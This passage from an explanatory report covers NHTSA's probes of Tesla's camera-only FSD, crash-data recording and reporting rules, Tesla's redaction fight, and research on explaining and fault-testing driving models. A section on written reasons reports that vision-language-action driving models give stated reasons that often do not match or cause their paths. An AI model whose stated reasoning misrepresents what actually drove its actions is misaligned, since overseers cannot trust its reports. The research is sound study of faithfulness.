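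Tesla may have answered in confidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla sought confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so the agency had no public version to release. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argues that publishing data on eight reported crashes would help competitors by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. Outsiders would need much of the same information to work out why FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead.

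### Did fewer false alarms lead to more misses?

One sequence of events could explain both investigations: Tesla stopped using radar, its cars began braking for shadows, engineers made the software less likely to brake, and cars then hit things they should have avoided. The dates are compatible with this. Complaints rose within months of the sensor change, the updates followed in early 2022, and the fatal crash happened in November 2023. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's braking data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone.

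However, nothing in the public files shows that the updates caused the misses. The visibility investigation covers many more models and years, but only FSD, which Tesla largely rebuilt as an end-to-end model in 2024. A setting that engineers changed in 2022 may no longer have applied after the rebuild. The conditions also differ, since shadows on a sunny day add sharp edges to an image, while fog and glare remove them. Losing radar left the software with less evidence, which could have made both errors more common without either causing the other.

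A drop in complaints about needless braking doesn't show whether a car has become better at detecting obstacles. Suppose a car brakes needlessly 100 times in a million miles and misses 10 real obstacles. If engineers only raise the threshold for braking, it might brake needlessly 20 times and miss 15 obstacles. If they train a better network, it might brake needlessly 20 times and miss 8. Drivers would experience the same improvement in both cases, because they notice most needless braking but may never learn of a missed object unless the car comes close to hitting it.

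In request 16 of the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the figures that would distinguish these cases. For each update that reduced false braking in poor visibility, it wants counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and a description of any trade-offs Tesla observed. But the request covers only updates released since 1 April 2023, so it leaves out the two from early 2022, the only updates NHTSA named when it closed the braking case.

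### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021, reportedly against the advice of some of its engineers, who warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras. Musk defended the decision in private messages to a news site's editor, which are quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote, and he expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with radar. He acknowledged that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time.

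Musk's argument has some force for older automotive radar. An extra sensor could not make a car worse if the software ignored it whenever it was unhelpful, but real software sometimes relies on the wrong sensor. If the software drops stationary radar echoes to avoid braking for overpasses, the radar will not help much in detecting a stopped car in fog.

The braking complaints are weak evidence against his argument. If radar had been a major source of false alarms, removing it should have made unexpected braking rarer, but complaints increased within months. However, publicity also drove complaints, and NHTSA published no comparison with similar cars that still used radar.

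Critics reply that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Electrek, which has long opposed the camera-only approach, also points out that the nine crashes happened in conditions that impair cameras. Radar copes better with fog and dust, and even a radar too crude to control the brakes could help reveal that the cameras are failing. For example, if the radar detects a vehicle moving 60 metres ahead while the cameras show an empty road, the mismatch is a reason to warn the driver.

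Both sides may eventually learn more from "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary stage. Judging only by the title, Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches things cameras miss. NHTSA describes the document as apparently relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, which makes Electrek's guess more plausible but does not show what Tesla concluded. NHTSA also requested related emails, test records and design documents, but those were among the answers postponed to September.

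The crash count does not decide the matter either, because human drivers also crash in fog and glare. Tesla says FSD is far safer than human driving, but the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, says this claim appears to rest on misleading and incomplete statistics. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crashes per mile with FSD on. To compare cameras alone with cameras and radar, NHTSA would also need to know how many of those miles the cars drove in poor visibility, which the mileage request does not cover.

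## What vehicles must record and what companies must disclose

NHTSA can obtain video, alerts and planned paths from Tesla only if the cars saved them. The law requires cars to save some data, and the company decides what else they save. Most of the legal requirements cover data that shows how fast a car was going or whether a human was driving, which doesn't explain why the software ignored a person in the road.

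### Event data recorders

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data about a car's movements when it detects a crash. In the US, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations does not require carmakers to install one, but it sets the minimum data that an installed recorder must save. These include the car's speed, the accelerator position, whether the brake was on, and when the airbags fired. The original rule requires five seconds of data from before the crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds, at ten readings a second, for future cars. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent or a court order to access them.

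None of the required data describes the road ahead, and a collision with a pedestrian may leave no record at all. Unless an airbag fires, the recorder has to save data only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits a person of mass m and carries them along, its speed falls by about

v × m / (M + m).

A 2,000-kilogram car that hits a 70-kilogram person at 40 mph slows by only about 1.4 mph, or 2.2 km/h. The collision could easily kill the pedestrian without reaching the trigger.

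The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024. The UN's technical standard for them, Regulation 160, adds a recording trigger for cars with a device that protects pedestrians, such as a bonnet that pops up on impact. EU law requires the data to be anonymous and lets only national authorities use it, for accident research.

### Logs of when the system was driving

UN Regulation 157 was adopted in 2020 for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires a second device, the data storage system for automated driving, which saves a time stamp whenever the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, has a severe failure or detects a collision. The regulation treats 2,500 time stamps as roughly six months of use, and national law determines who may read them. The EU's 2022 rules for fully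 automated vehicles require a similar log.

These logs can show whether the human or the system was driving. They record the start of an emergency manoeuvre, but not a failure to start one when it was needed. They also omit objects that the software detected and then discarded, and paths that the planner rejected. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which adds a documented safety case and monitoring of cars in service. Through that monitoring, a manufacturer might have to explain why its software discarded a pedestrian it had detected, but only after the manufacturer learned that this had happened.

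China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which began to apply in January 2026, requires more than time stamps. It covers data about the car, the system, the driver and the driving environment. Data on what the system perceived could help investigators tell whether it missed a pedestrian or detected one but gave it too little weight. However, these data might not include detections that a filter removed before the software produced its final list of objects.

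Britain has left most of the detail to later regulations. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require companies to collect and share information, and makes it an offence to withhold or falsify certain safety information. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

### Sensor data and company logs

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires a self-driving car that a company deploys for public use to have a separate mechanism that captures sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The mechanism must store the data in a read-only format, and the company must preserve them for three years. In the Tempe crash, these data would have been the record most likely to show the pedestrian, and 30 seconds would have covered the whole approach several times over. But the statute does not mention confidence scores, discarded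 detections or rejected paths, so a company could comply and still have no record of what its software did with the sensor data.

Companies' own logs often hold much more, as Uber's did, but no US federal rule specifies what they must contain. Part 576 of the federal regulations requires manufacturers to keep for ten years any records of malfunctions that may affect safety, but the rule helps only if the car made a record and someone recognised a malfunction in it.

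### What a US crash report must contain

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) governs reporting but does not require a car to record anything. It was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June, and lasts three years from the date of issue. In 2026 NHTSA sought to extend and modify the order's information collection, which needs separate approval from the White House budget office. Consumer Reports (2026) and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, filed comments in May.

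A company named in the order must report a crash if its system was on, or if someone tried to switch it on, at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order also covers crashes to which the car's steering, braking or acceleration allegedly contributed, even if the car touched nothing.

Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing after the crash. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly, generally if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

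Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a driver assistance system solely because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports criticised the change, arguing that NHTSA should strengthen the reporting programme instead. A crash in which a Tesla fails to detect a barrier and has to be towed away can now go unreported if no airbag deploys, nobody needs hospital treatment and no vulnerable road user is hit.

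The five-day reporting period starts when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from an unverified news story, complaint or lawsuit. The first report may therefore contain very little. The company must update it after receiving materially new information in certain fields, including the narrative and the availability of data. However, NHTSA notes that the order does not require companies to take further steps to gather details, so a company that does not know why its car failed to brake can leave the cause unexplained.

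### A car that sees a pedestrian and does not brake

The table shows what each record would have to preserve if a robotaxi's lidar detected a pedestrian, its tracker discarded the detection, and the car hit her at 40 mph without braking or deploying an airbag. Regulation 157 would not apply to a robotaxi in a city, but the table includes its event log for comparison.

| Fact | US event data recorder | UN event log | California sensor record | NHTSA crash report |
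|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system was driving | No | Yes | Implied, because the rule covers collisions in autonomous mode | Yes |
| The car did not brake | Probably not, because the impact is below the trigger | Only that no emergency manoeuvre began | Not expressly | Only if the company describes it |
| The pedestrian was within the sensors' view | No | No | Yes, if a sensor picked her up | Only if the company describes it |
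| The tracker discarded her | No | No | No | Only if the company knows and describes it |
| The planner considered braking and rejected it | No | No | No | Only if the company knows and describes it |

An investigator could use California's record to establish that the woman was visible. To learn that the tracker discarded her, the investigator would need the company's logs or would have to run the same software on the saved data. If she had jumped clear at the last moment, the software would have made the same error, but there would have been no collision to trigger the California record and no crash to report to NHTSA.

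Everything in the last two rows therefore depends on the written narrative in the crash report. A company can leave an important fact out of the narrative, as Cruise did with the dragging, and can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative from the public.

### The dispute over Tesla's redactions

Companies can ask to withhold the software version and the field on operating conditions, as well as the narrative. NHTSA tells them to keep their claims narrow and to bracket the specific words in the narrative that they want to protect, but a company can bracket the whole narrative.

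Senator Markey's office describes Tesla as the only company that regularly redacts these details, and asks why NHTSA allows it. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the agency, wrote in 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee that the redactions "may not be limited to information that is confidential business information", according to Torque News.

Popa reports that Tesla blacked out all three fields for the two Teslas that stopped in freeway lanes in October 2025. Outside the US, the Dutch regulator, which approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes whose federal records are redacted.

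The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 for the missing data. Tesla filed a motion opposing the release, arguing that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, and so learn cheaply what Tesla had paid to find out. *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025) quotes Tesla's warning in the same motion that rivals might draw "speculative conclusions" from preliminary investigations and use them in marketing. Hurd doubts that protecting a company from such harm should outweigh public safety. In a separate letter about 22 crashes, Tesla said its answers would reveal how its cars transmit data.

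Tesla also cited owners' privacy. The Post's lawyers had argued that a car's software version could hardly be secret, since drivers can look it up on the car's screen. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla replied that owners share such details, along with where a crash happened and what they were doing beforehand, expecting Tesla to keep them private.

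In March 2026 a federal judge ruled mostly for Tesla on the version and narrative fields. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) explains that one driver's access to one car's data did not make the whole collection public. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's practice of granting Tesla's requests, which the company had come to rely on. But the agency had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information. It had not shown that releasing Tesla's operating-conditions field would cause harm either, as Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) also reports.

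The judge thought the privacy interest in crash locations was barely more than trivial, because a location in a spreadsheet does not by itself identify anyone, but asked for more information before deciding. Privacy is the weakest argument for secrecy. NHTSA already removes personal information from the published data, including the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, and privacy gives little reason to hide whether a car braked.

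The ruling decides only what the Freedom of Information Act requires, not whether publication would improve safety. Courts consider how the company in question treats the information, so other companies' openness does not count against Tesla. Leaks also do little to help a requester. In *Greenspan v. DOT* (Department of Justice, 2025), another case over Tesla records held by NHTSA, the court held that the requester had to identify public information that duplicated what was withheld, and that similar material was not enough.

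Tesla's argument is strongest for a table that links every crash to a software version, since a rival could use it to see which releases had trouble. It is weaker for a sentence such as "the pedestrian crossed from the left and the car did not slow down", which reveals very little about the engineering. NHTSA could insist on the narrow brackets that its instructions describe. Because the judge relied partly on the agency's past assurances, a stricter practice might lead to a different result for future reports.

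Redaction hides information from the public and outside researchers, but NHTSA still receives the full text. Missing data are a more serious problem because NHTSA does not have them either.

### Crashes that send no data

A car can report its own crash over the mobile network only if its equipment survives and has a signal. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor connectivity or damage can prevent it from capturing some events. Senator Markey's office says Tesla has reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes because the impact disabled the equipment.

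Losing data from a small share of crashes can still distort the record badly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 crashes are fatal, and vehicles send no data from 30% of the fatal crashes and 2% of the others. The company would be missing fewer than 3% of all crashes, but 6 of the 20 fatal ones.

The reporting order partly makes up for this, because a fatal crash usually attracts police, journalists or lawyers, and Tesla must report the crash once it hears of it from any of them. But those sources may not reveal whether the system was on, because the driver may be dead or may not mention it. NHTSA accepts that some crashes are probably missing from its data for that reason. Makers of cars with little telemetry may not hear of a crash at all unless the owner contacts them. A company that collects more data can therefore appear to have more crashes than one that collects less, so comparing raw totals can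 be unfair to Tesla.

The totals also depend on the time window. Tesla's public safety statistics count a crash against Full Self-Driving if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If the driver takes control from the system eight seconds before the car hits an obstacle, the crash belongs in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's statistics.

NHTSA has described its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a means of comparing companies. Senators Markey and Blumenthal want the agency to collect mileage, fleet size and road conditions, and to require reports of events without a crash, such as sudden stops and traffic violations. These changes would make crash rates easier to check and would capture some near misses, but they do not include a record of objects that a vehicle's software discarded.

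### Is there too much data to keep?

The practical objection to a broader recording rule is the volume of data. Eight cameras that each take 30 two-megapixel images a second, at one byte per pixel, produce 480 megabytes a second before compression, or about 1.7 terabytes an hour. Storing all of that from every private car and sending it to the manufacturer would be expensive and would raise privacy concerns for everyone the cars pass.

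A record of what the software discards would be far smaller than uncompressed video. If the software considers 1,000 possible objects ten times a second and saves 50 bytes about each, including its score and the rule that removed it, it records half a megabyte a second. Saving 200 candidate paths at the same rate, each with 50 points of 8 bytes, adds 0.8 megabytes a second. Thirty seconds of both would be about 39 megabytes, compared with 14.4 gigabytes for the video.

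These figures are illustrative, but a difference of several hundred times would still be large even if they were quite inaccurate. Volume is a good reason not to keep all the video from every drive, but half a minute of discards is small enough to save after a collision. It is harder to decide when to save them, because a car that has discarded its detection of a pedestrian may not detect that anything happened. Keeping the discards continuously would avoid this problem but would take almost 5 gigabytes of storage for each hour of driving.

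A rule requiring vehicles to list what they discard would suit a modular system better than a pure end-to-end model, which may have no discards to list. For an end-to-end model, the nearest equivalent would be to save the sensor data and an exact copy of the network.

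## Explaining the decision of a learned driving model

An engineer can rerun a learned model and get the same path using the sensor data and an exact copy of the network, as long as the car also saved any random numbers the model used. But the values the network calculated along the way have no labels, so even a complete record can leave it unclear why the car failed to react.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a ladder that has fallen across its lane. The cameras have a clear view of the ladder, and the model keeps its speed. In a drastically simplified model, the planned speed would be

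v = 20 − w × z,

where z, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the network registers the ladder, and w is how much a fully registered ladder slows the car. If z is 0 and w is 15, the network never registered the ladder, and the planned speed is 20 metres a second. If z is 0.9 and w is 0.1, the network registered the ladder clearly but gave it little weight, and the planned speed is 19.91. A bystander could not tell these failures apart, but they need different repairs. An engineer would have to teach one network to recognise ladders and the other to slow down for them.

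Anyone could look up z and w in this toy model, but a real network has no such entries. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied PlanT 2.0, a research planner with 41.4 million learned numbers, none of them designed to represent a ladder.

Researchers have several methods for working out what a network responded to. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. An explanation can sound right and still be unfaithful, so each method needs testing.

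### Maps of influential pixels

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Many methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. *TuringPAI* (2026) includes such maps for a planned path and seven camera views, and they highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near a crossing. These areas look sensible, but that does not prove the path depended on them.

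Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, made maps by blanking out parts of the images and rerunning the planner. They used three end-to-end planners, each with six cameras, on recorded drives from nuScenes. Their method divides the images into small patches and scores a set of patches S as

F(S) = a × (shift in the path without S) − b × (shift in the path with only S),

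where a and b set the balance between the two parts. A high score means that the planner changes its path without these patches and roughly reproduces the path from them alone. The search starts with groups of neighbouring patches, repeatedly adds the group that raises the score most, and then ranks the patches inside each group in the same way. Each patch's contribution to the score becomes its value on the map.

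A test of faithfulness removes patches in order of importance and measures how well the planner keeps to its original path. If the ranking is right, the path should change early, so a lower score is better. On the UniAD planner, the average score during removal was 0.154, compared with 0.340 for a simpler method based on random masks. Each map took about 21 minutes to compute on that planner.

The test and the method both blank out patches, and a planner trained without blank patches may react to the blanks themselves. *What Do They See?* (2026) avoids this problem by filling the gap with a realistic background.

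The maps contained information about risk. Yang and colleagues measured how concentrated the influence was in each map. On a score based on these measurements, a path that would have hit something scored higher than one that would not about 77% of the time. But such a map explains the path the planner chose, so it is better at showing what the planner relied on than what it neglected. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) adds that such maps highlight only the most prominent influence, although driving decisions usually have several.

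### Attention weights as a shortcut

Many networks also calculate attention weights, which control how much information flows from each input to each output. Because the model already computes these weights when it runs, they are a convenient but possibly misleading ranking of how much each input mattered.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested that reading in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so they could delete one object at a time, rerun the planner and compare the plans. They scored each object as

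R = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift in path / 1.5 m)

and counted it as relevant if R was above 1. They needed these divisors because merely reordering the list changed the plan, though rarely by more than 2.0 metres a second or 1.5 metres.

On straight roads with one lane in each direction, the most sensitive way of combining the attention weights found 98.3% of the relevant objects. When two objects were relevant at once, which happened only on wider roads and at intersections, it found fewer than half of them. With a stricter cutoff, only about a quarter of the objects it flagged on straight roads were relevant, compared with about half of those it flagged at intersections.

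In one scene, PlanT's attention weights highlighted a vehicle directly ahead that was leaving the intersection, but not the one crossing the car's path. The researchers suggest this may be because PlanT was trained to imitate a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to whatever is directly ahead.

### Removing an object and rerunning the model

Deleting an object directly measures its effect on the path, but deletions from camera images have to look real. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three editing tools. They chose the tool with the highest rating, 4.61 out of 5, which could also remove shadows and reflections. They still discarded edits that left visible traces of the object, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

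Deleting an object from a scene can fail to reveal that it caused the car's decision, even when the deletion is perfect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a scene in which two objects each force the car to stop. The car still stops if either one is deleted, so both look irrelevant. The paper's proposed method starts with an empty scene and adds each object separately.

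An emptier scene may also be unfamiliar to the model. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted other vehicles from simulations based on Waymo's public driving data. With no other vehicles left, the models went off the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. If a model's path changes after an object is deleted, the change may therefore reflect the unfamiliar scene as well as the missing object.

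*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that vision-language models changed their decisions about equally often whether researchers masked relevant or irrelevant objects, whereas people changed theirs only when relevant objects were masked.

### Reading the network's internal values

If an end-to-end model outputs no readable object list, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal values to predict whether a given object is in the scene. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of those values. If the probe predicts correctly on new scenes, the internal values contain information about the object.

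Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, made simulated images that differed only in whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. They probed five small models, one in two versions. Up to 20 metres, probes of the later vision layers were almost perfect. At 30 metres and beyond, the probes were less accurate, especially for barrels, which at 30 metres covered only about 34 by 43 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image.

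The researchers also asked the models questions about the images. If both the probe and the model get the answer wrong, they call it a perceptual failure, because the information is missing or a linear probe cannot read it. If the probe is right and the model is wrong, they call it a cognitive failure. One model did little better than chance when asked which blinker was on for a truck 5 metres ahead, although a probe of its last layer was almost perfect. These categories roughly match a ladder that a driving model never registered and one that it registered but gave little weight, but the models in this study only had to answer questions, not choose a path.

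Reading information from a model's internal values with a probe does not prove that the model uses that information, as *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) points out. A stronger test changes the internal values and checks whether the output changes. In one such test, a model had described someone crossing the road, but it left the person out when Theodoridis and colleagues shifted its internal values in the direction a probe had learned for "no person".

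Jeon and colleagues applied this test to driving models. Their probes predicted where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong mainly in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. They then altered the model's internal values for a vehicle, either to place it in the car's path or to correct a wrong prediction.

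The car's plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases for the three models, or 62% of the 181 cases. The models therefore often used the information that the probes read. But the researchers also used a probe to read the car's plan instead of letting the car drive it, and only 34 of those cases involved correcting an error.

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, instead applied sparse autoencoders to a single-camera path planner. A sparse autoencoder splits the planner's internal values into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers don't have to choose the components in advance, but they still have to work out what each one represents.

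### Written reasons

Vision-language-action models generate text about the scene before they output a path. The text might typically say that the car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, but several studies have found it unreliable.

Manalu and colleagues tested four such models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. They rewrote the decision in each model's text, let the model go on to generate a path, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

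Changing the written decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras. Changing the decision moved ORION's path no more than paraphrasing it did. On the same recordings as Alpamayo, rewriting the decision moved AutoVLA's path by 0.26 metres, while deleting the text moved it by 0.67 metres. AutoVLA's path seemed to depend more on the presence of text than on its meaning.

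The researchers also compared the direction named in each model's unedited text with the direction of its path. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side named in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. This measure may exaggerate the problem, because a car that nudges left around a truck may be back in its lane by the end of the path.

AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset, but rewriting the decision had little effect on the path there too. Agreement between the text and the path is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other. Both may have followed from the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives.

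When the researchers deleted an object named in the text, the new text never described it as still present. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed almost the same.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason for such mismatches. They trained models on about 50,000 samples from real drives and withheld different kinds of information. The scores below come from simulated driving, and higher is better.

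| Information in training | Written reasoning | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, the car's motion and route | Yes | 92.38 |
| Images, the car's motion and route | No | 92.60 |
| The car's motion and route only | No | 92.54 |
| Images only | Yes | 79.19 |

The model without images could not have detected a ladder, yet it scored as well as the others. Most of the test driving was evidently predictable from the car's speed, recent movement and route.

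When the researchers then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the planned direction reversed. In every output they inspected from one model, the text still gave a correct reason for going in the original direction.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 13 models answered questions about causes in traffic scenes with how accurately they predicted paths. The correlation was −0.1, but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate positive or negative one. In a separate test, contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path. Because that test used only one scene, its result does not conflict with the modest average effect that Manalu and colleagues measured.

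### What each method would return for the ladder

The speeds in the table come from the toy model, and the other entries are what an engineer would expect based on the studies above.

| Method | Ladder never registered | Ladder registered but given little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Nothing marked at the ladder | A faint mark at most |
| Removing the ladder | Speed stays at 20 m/s | Speed rises from 19.91 to 20 m/s |
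| Probe for ladders | No ladder | Ladder |
| Raising z to 1 inside the network | Speed falls to 5 m/s | Speed stays at about 19.9 m/s |
| Written reason | Probably no mention of the ladder | May mention the ladder, or even a plan to slow down for it |

Removing the ladder changes the speed by at most 0.09 metres a second, far below the cutoff of 2.0 that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used, so the ladder would count as irrelevant by their measure in both cases. That correctly describes the ladder's effect on the car but does not explain that effect. The written reason is not conclusive either, because a model that registered the ladder might still produce text about a clear road.

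Only the tests on internal values distinguish the two failures, and they take preparation. To train a probe, an engineer would need many images of roads with and without ladders. A probe trained on another object might work instead, though this may depend on the model. In most of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues examined, the internal signals for a pedestrian and a barrel were fairly similar, but in InternVL3.5 they were much less similar.

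A single probe reading could also be wrong. On real photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away, the same probes were right for 82% to 98% of images, depending on the model. They would probably be less accurate for a ladder farther away.

### Do readable steps solve the problem?

In a modular system, an engineer could first check the object list. If the planner receives only that list and a ladder is missing from it, the omission fully explains why the planner did not react, so there is no need to test whether the explanation is faithful. If the ladder is on the list and engineers wrote the planner's rules by hand, they can look for the rule that made the planner ignore it, as the NTSB did with Uber's "other" objects.

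Critics can reply that readable steps also mislead. PlanT 2.0 has a readable object list, but its planner is a learned network. The list confirms that the planner had access to the crossing vehicle, but not how much that vehicle affected its decision, and the attention weights pointed to the wrong vehicle. If a ladder is missing from the list, the reason is just as hard to find, because the detector is usually a learned network too. An entry can also be clear but false, like the side impact in Cruise's log. And if the modules also pass each other unlabelled values, the planner may react to something that is not on the list.

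These objections weaken the case for modular designs but don't overturn it. An engineer can use a readable list to determine within minutes whether to examine the detector or the planner. With a pure end-to-end model, even this first step may require a purpose-built probe. If the faulty part of a modular system is a learned network, the engineer will then need the same methods used on end-to-end models to find out why it failed.

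## Experiments that insert missed objects and replay recorded drives

Probes and image edits can show whether a network registered a ladder, but not how much harm a miss would do, which depends on how the rest of the car behaves over the next few seconds. Engineers can find out by causing the miss in a simulator or by rerunning software on a recording of a real incident.

### Making an object disappear

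Fault insertion means making one part of a system fail on purpose and observing the effect on the rest. Engineers run a simulated drive many times without a fault, then repeat it while altering the list of objects that perception sends to the planner. They might delete a vehicle from the list for half a second, report it late or in the wrong place, or add one that doesn't exist. A deleted vehicle is still on the simulated road, so the autonomous car can hit it. Everything else stays the same, so any consistent difference in braking or collisions should come from the fault.

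Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, ran six driving scenarios 120 times each without faults. Their simulated car's cruise control kept it at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and its emergency braking responded to any obstacle less than 1.2 seconds from impact. The car had no collisions when following another vehicle on a highway.

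The researchers then made the vehicle ahead vanish from the perception output. When it was gone for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. On average, the car began braking 0.6 seconds after the true distance required it. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 19 metres in that time.

The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared in the object list. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its estimate of the danger. The NTSB found that Uber's software similarly lost a pedestrian's tracking history in Tempe, although the cause there was a changed label, not a gap in detection.

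A fallback rule that slowed the car whenever perception became unstable cut the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and added 6.8% to the average travel time. Another rule required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car braked hard for it. This reduced needless emergency braking by 63.7%, but the researchers did not separately report how much it delayed braking for real vehicles.

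The 27.3% is the chance of a collision once the vehicle has vanished from the car's perception, and it doesn't measure how often this happens on real roads. The baseline figures also appear inconsistent. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the fault-free runs, although the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds, above the 1.2-second trigger. The car may have underestimated the time to collision. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the mechanism, which follows directly from the controller keeping no memory of lost objects.

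### Which missed object, and for how long?

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a harder manoeuvre on a larger scale. In 18,356 simulated runs, a car had to find a gap and cross a junction without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. The researchers inserted faults in 9,661 of the runs.

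Deleting a crossing car multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, while adding a phantom car multiplied them by 2.2. About one baseline run in a hundred ended in a collision, so the deletions raised the rate to roughly one in twenty. These averages understate the effect of an actual miss, because many runs counted as faulty had no fault. The researchers set the chance of a fault between 1% and 50%, averaging 18%, and in half the test conditions the software decided at random, once at the start of the run, whether the fault would occur.

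The effect also depended on which car the fault involved. For missed and phantom cars combined, a fault involving the first car in the stream multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.1, but one involving the third car cut the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. The researchers attribute this to the timing at this junction. Wrong information about the third car may have led the software to choose a safer gap by luck. A test that always deleted the third car would have suggested that missed objects make driving safer.

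Delay had a similar threshold. Passing on the object list 0.29 seconds late had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one.

Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the car came to other vehicles, but those results are harder to accept. The closest distance shrank by 1.62 metres when the chance of a fault was 1%, and by 1.52 metres when it was 25%. A rarer fault should not have had a larger effect, so something else probably differed between the baseline and the other runs. The collision results do not have this problem, since the odds of a collision showed no statistically significant change at fault chances of 1% and 5% and rose steadily at higher chances.

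Both experiments require an object list to edit. For a pure end-to-end model without such a list, engineers would have to edit images or internal values instead.

### Ranking errors by their consequences

A perception system makes too many errors for engineers to simulate each one. Kaul and colleagues rank errors by the effort a car would need to cope with them, using recorded drives in which people have labelled the real objects.

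For a missed object, their measure is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. Let u be the speed at which the car is closing on the object, R the distance to it, and t the car's reaction time. If the object keeps a constant speed, the car must get rid of its closing speed within the distance left after it reacts, which requires braking of

a = u² / (2 × (R − u × t)).

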